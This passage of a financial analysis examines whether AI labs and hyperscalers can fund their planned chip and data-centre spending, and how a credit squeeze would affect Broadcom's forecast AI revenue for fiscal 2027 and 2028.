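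Meta has less financial room. The figures in the table imply that its business generated almost $33 billion in the summer, nearly enough to cover its capital spending, but operating income fell 37 percent. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) attributes some of the fall to legal settlements worth billions of dollars, so it may be partly temporary. Meta also has no large cloud business to rent out any surplus chips. At the June price for Anthropic's racks, Meta's first gigawatt from Broadcom would cost about $35 billion, a quarter of what it plans to spend in 2026.

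Brill expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to fall to a low of about minus $200 billion in 2027 and be positive again by 2029. If he is right, they will need outside money throughout the period Tan's forecast covers. Brill is somewhat reassured that their annual EBITDA has grown by $323 billion since the end of 2024, while their debt has grown by $365 billion. But EBITDA leaves out write-downs, so it makes companies that spend heavily on chips that soon become obsolete look financially stronger than they are.

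The hyperscalers also compete with the labs for lenders. In the summer quarter, Amazon generated $42.4 billion from its operations and spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, a gap of about $35 billion. 金融界 reports that Amazon has become the world's fourth-largest bond issuer. An insurer that can lend to Amazon at an attractive rate has less reason to take a risk on OpenAI. If Brill's forecast is correct, this competition should ease in 2028, when the labs will need the most money.

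### How a squeeze would reach Broadcom

If lenders stopped making new AI loans in January 2027, Google and Meta would still have large incomes from advertising, and Google from its cloud business too. They would probably postpone unstarted data centres before leaving finished ones empty. Alphabet has $1.08 trillion of commitments, some running beyond 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*), so it could not cut everything at once. Because sites take so long to prepare, Broadcom's sales to Google and Meta might not change much for a year or more.

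A smaller budget could help Broadcom at first. Custom chips are cheaper than GPUs, so Google might keep its TPU orders and buy fewer chips from Nvidia. That would not help Broadcom for long if Google stopped building data centres.

If the special-purpose vehicles that pay for the racks could not borrow, Broadcom's sales to the labs could fall within a quarter or two. Broadcom might already have the orders and even the finished chips, but it would be foolish to deliver them without knowing who would pay. A large backlog therefore protects Broadcom less with the labs than with Google.

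Anthropic could probably keep buying through 2027. It has $264 billion in cash, investments and unused credit. With that, it could meet its existing commitments for the year from October 2026, spend $112 billion on chips not covered by the October deal, and still have about $81 billion, not counting anything it earns. But that would leave little for the 10 gigawatts planned for 2028.

OpenAI would be in trouble sooner. Barchart described the financing of its first 1.3 gigawatts of Broadcom chips as an open question earlier in 2026, and in October Broadcom was hoping for a preliminary agreement by the end of the year, according to 龙. Those chips make up about 13 percent of the capacity planned for 2027. If OpenAI took none of them, Broadcom would lose roughly $11 billion to $15 billion of the $115 billion in AI revenue it forecasts for fiscal 2027, depending on how much networking equipment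 OpenAI buys. Its AI revenue would still grow by more than 70 percent.

The fiscal 2028 forecast depends much more on investors continuing to fund the labs. The labs account for about three-quarters of the capacity planned for 2028, and the chips for their 15 gigawatts would cost about $525 billion at the June price. That is more than three-quarters of all the advanced-computing debt the Fed counted in the first ten months of 2026. The labs would also need data centres and electricity.

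If the labs could finance only half of their 2028 plans, Broadcom would lose between $63 billion and $86 billion of the $230 billion in AI revenue it forecasts. The remaining $144 billion to $167 billion would be 25 to 45 percent above the fiscal 2027 forecast of $115 billion, not double it as Tan expects. For revenue to fall below $115 billion, the labs would have to cancel at least two-thirds of their plans, or the hyperscalers would have to cut back too.

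Losses elsewhere in the industry might well affect the hyperscalers, because the same institutions lend to nearly everyone. The Fed expects mutual funds, pension funds, insurers, private lenders and banks to bear losses if the boom reverses. The largest American banks alone have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers and others that help finance advanced computing, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). A bank that lost money on a failed data-centre company might then lend less to OpenAI, even if OpenAI's sales had not changed.

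Broadcom could keep revenue up for a while by guaranteeing more debt, but it would be taking on the most risk when others were unwilling to take any.

### The investors Tan needs

Tan's forecast depends on some of the people he criticised. An insurer with a team of credit analysts is different from someone who buys AI shares on a tip, but lenders care what shareholders are willing to pay because they feel safer when more of the shareholders' money would be lost before theirs. In early October, investors in the $18 billion of junior debt for Anthropic's chips were waiting for Anthropic's share offering, according to the headline of a Wallstreetcn article that 龙 links to.

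High share prices also help AI companies buy chips. Anthropic sold its new shares at $83. At half that price, the same shares would have raised about $59 billion less, and that difference would buy 1.7 gigawatts of chips at the June price. If Tan is right that investors have extreme expectations, some of the money for Broadcom's chips comes from people who are paying too much for shares. If investors took his advice and learned more about AI companies, they might pay less, and Broadcom's customers would have less to spend.

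Tan could reply that uninformed investors are an unreliable source of money. Someone who understands that OpenAI will lose money for years is less likely to sell after one disappointing sales figure. Broadcom needs investors to stay for several years, so it might be better off with fewer but better-informed investors. This is reasonable, but Broadcom benefits only if the patient investors arrive before the others leave, and the labs need most of their money by the end of 2028.
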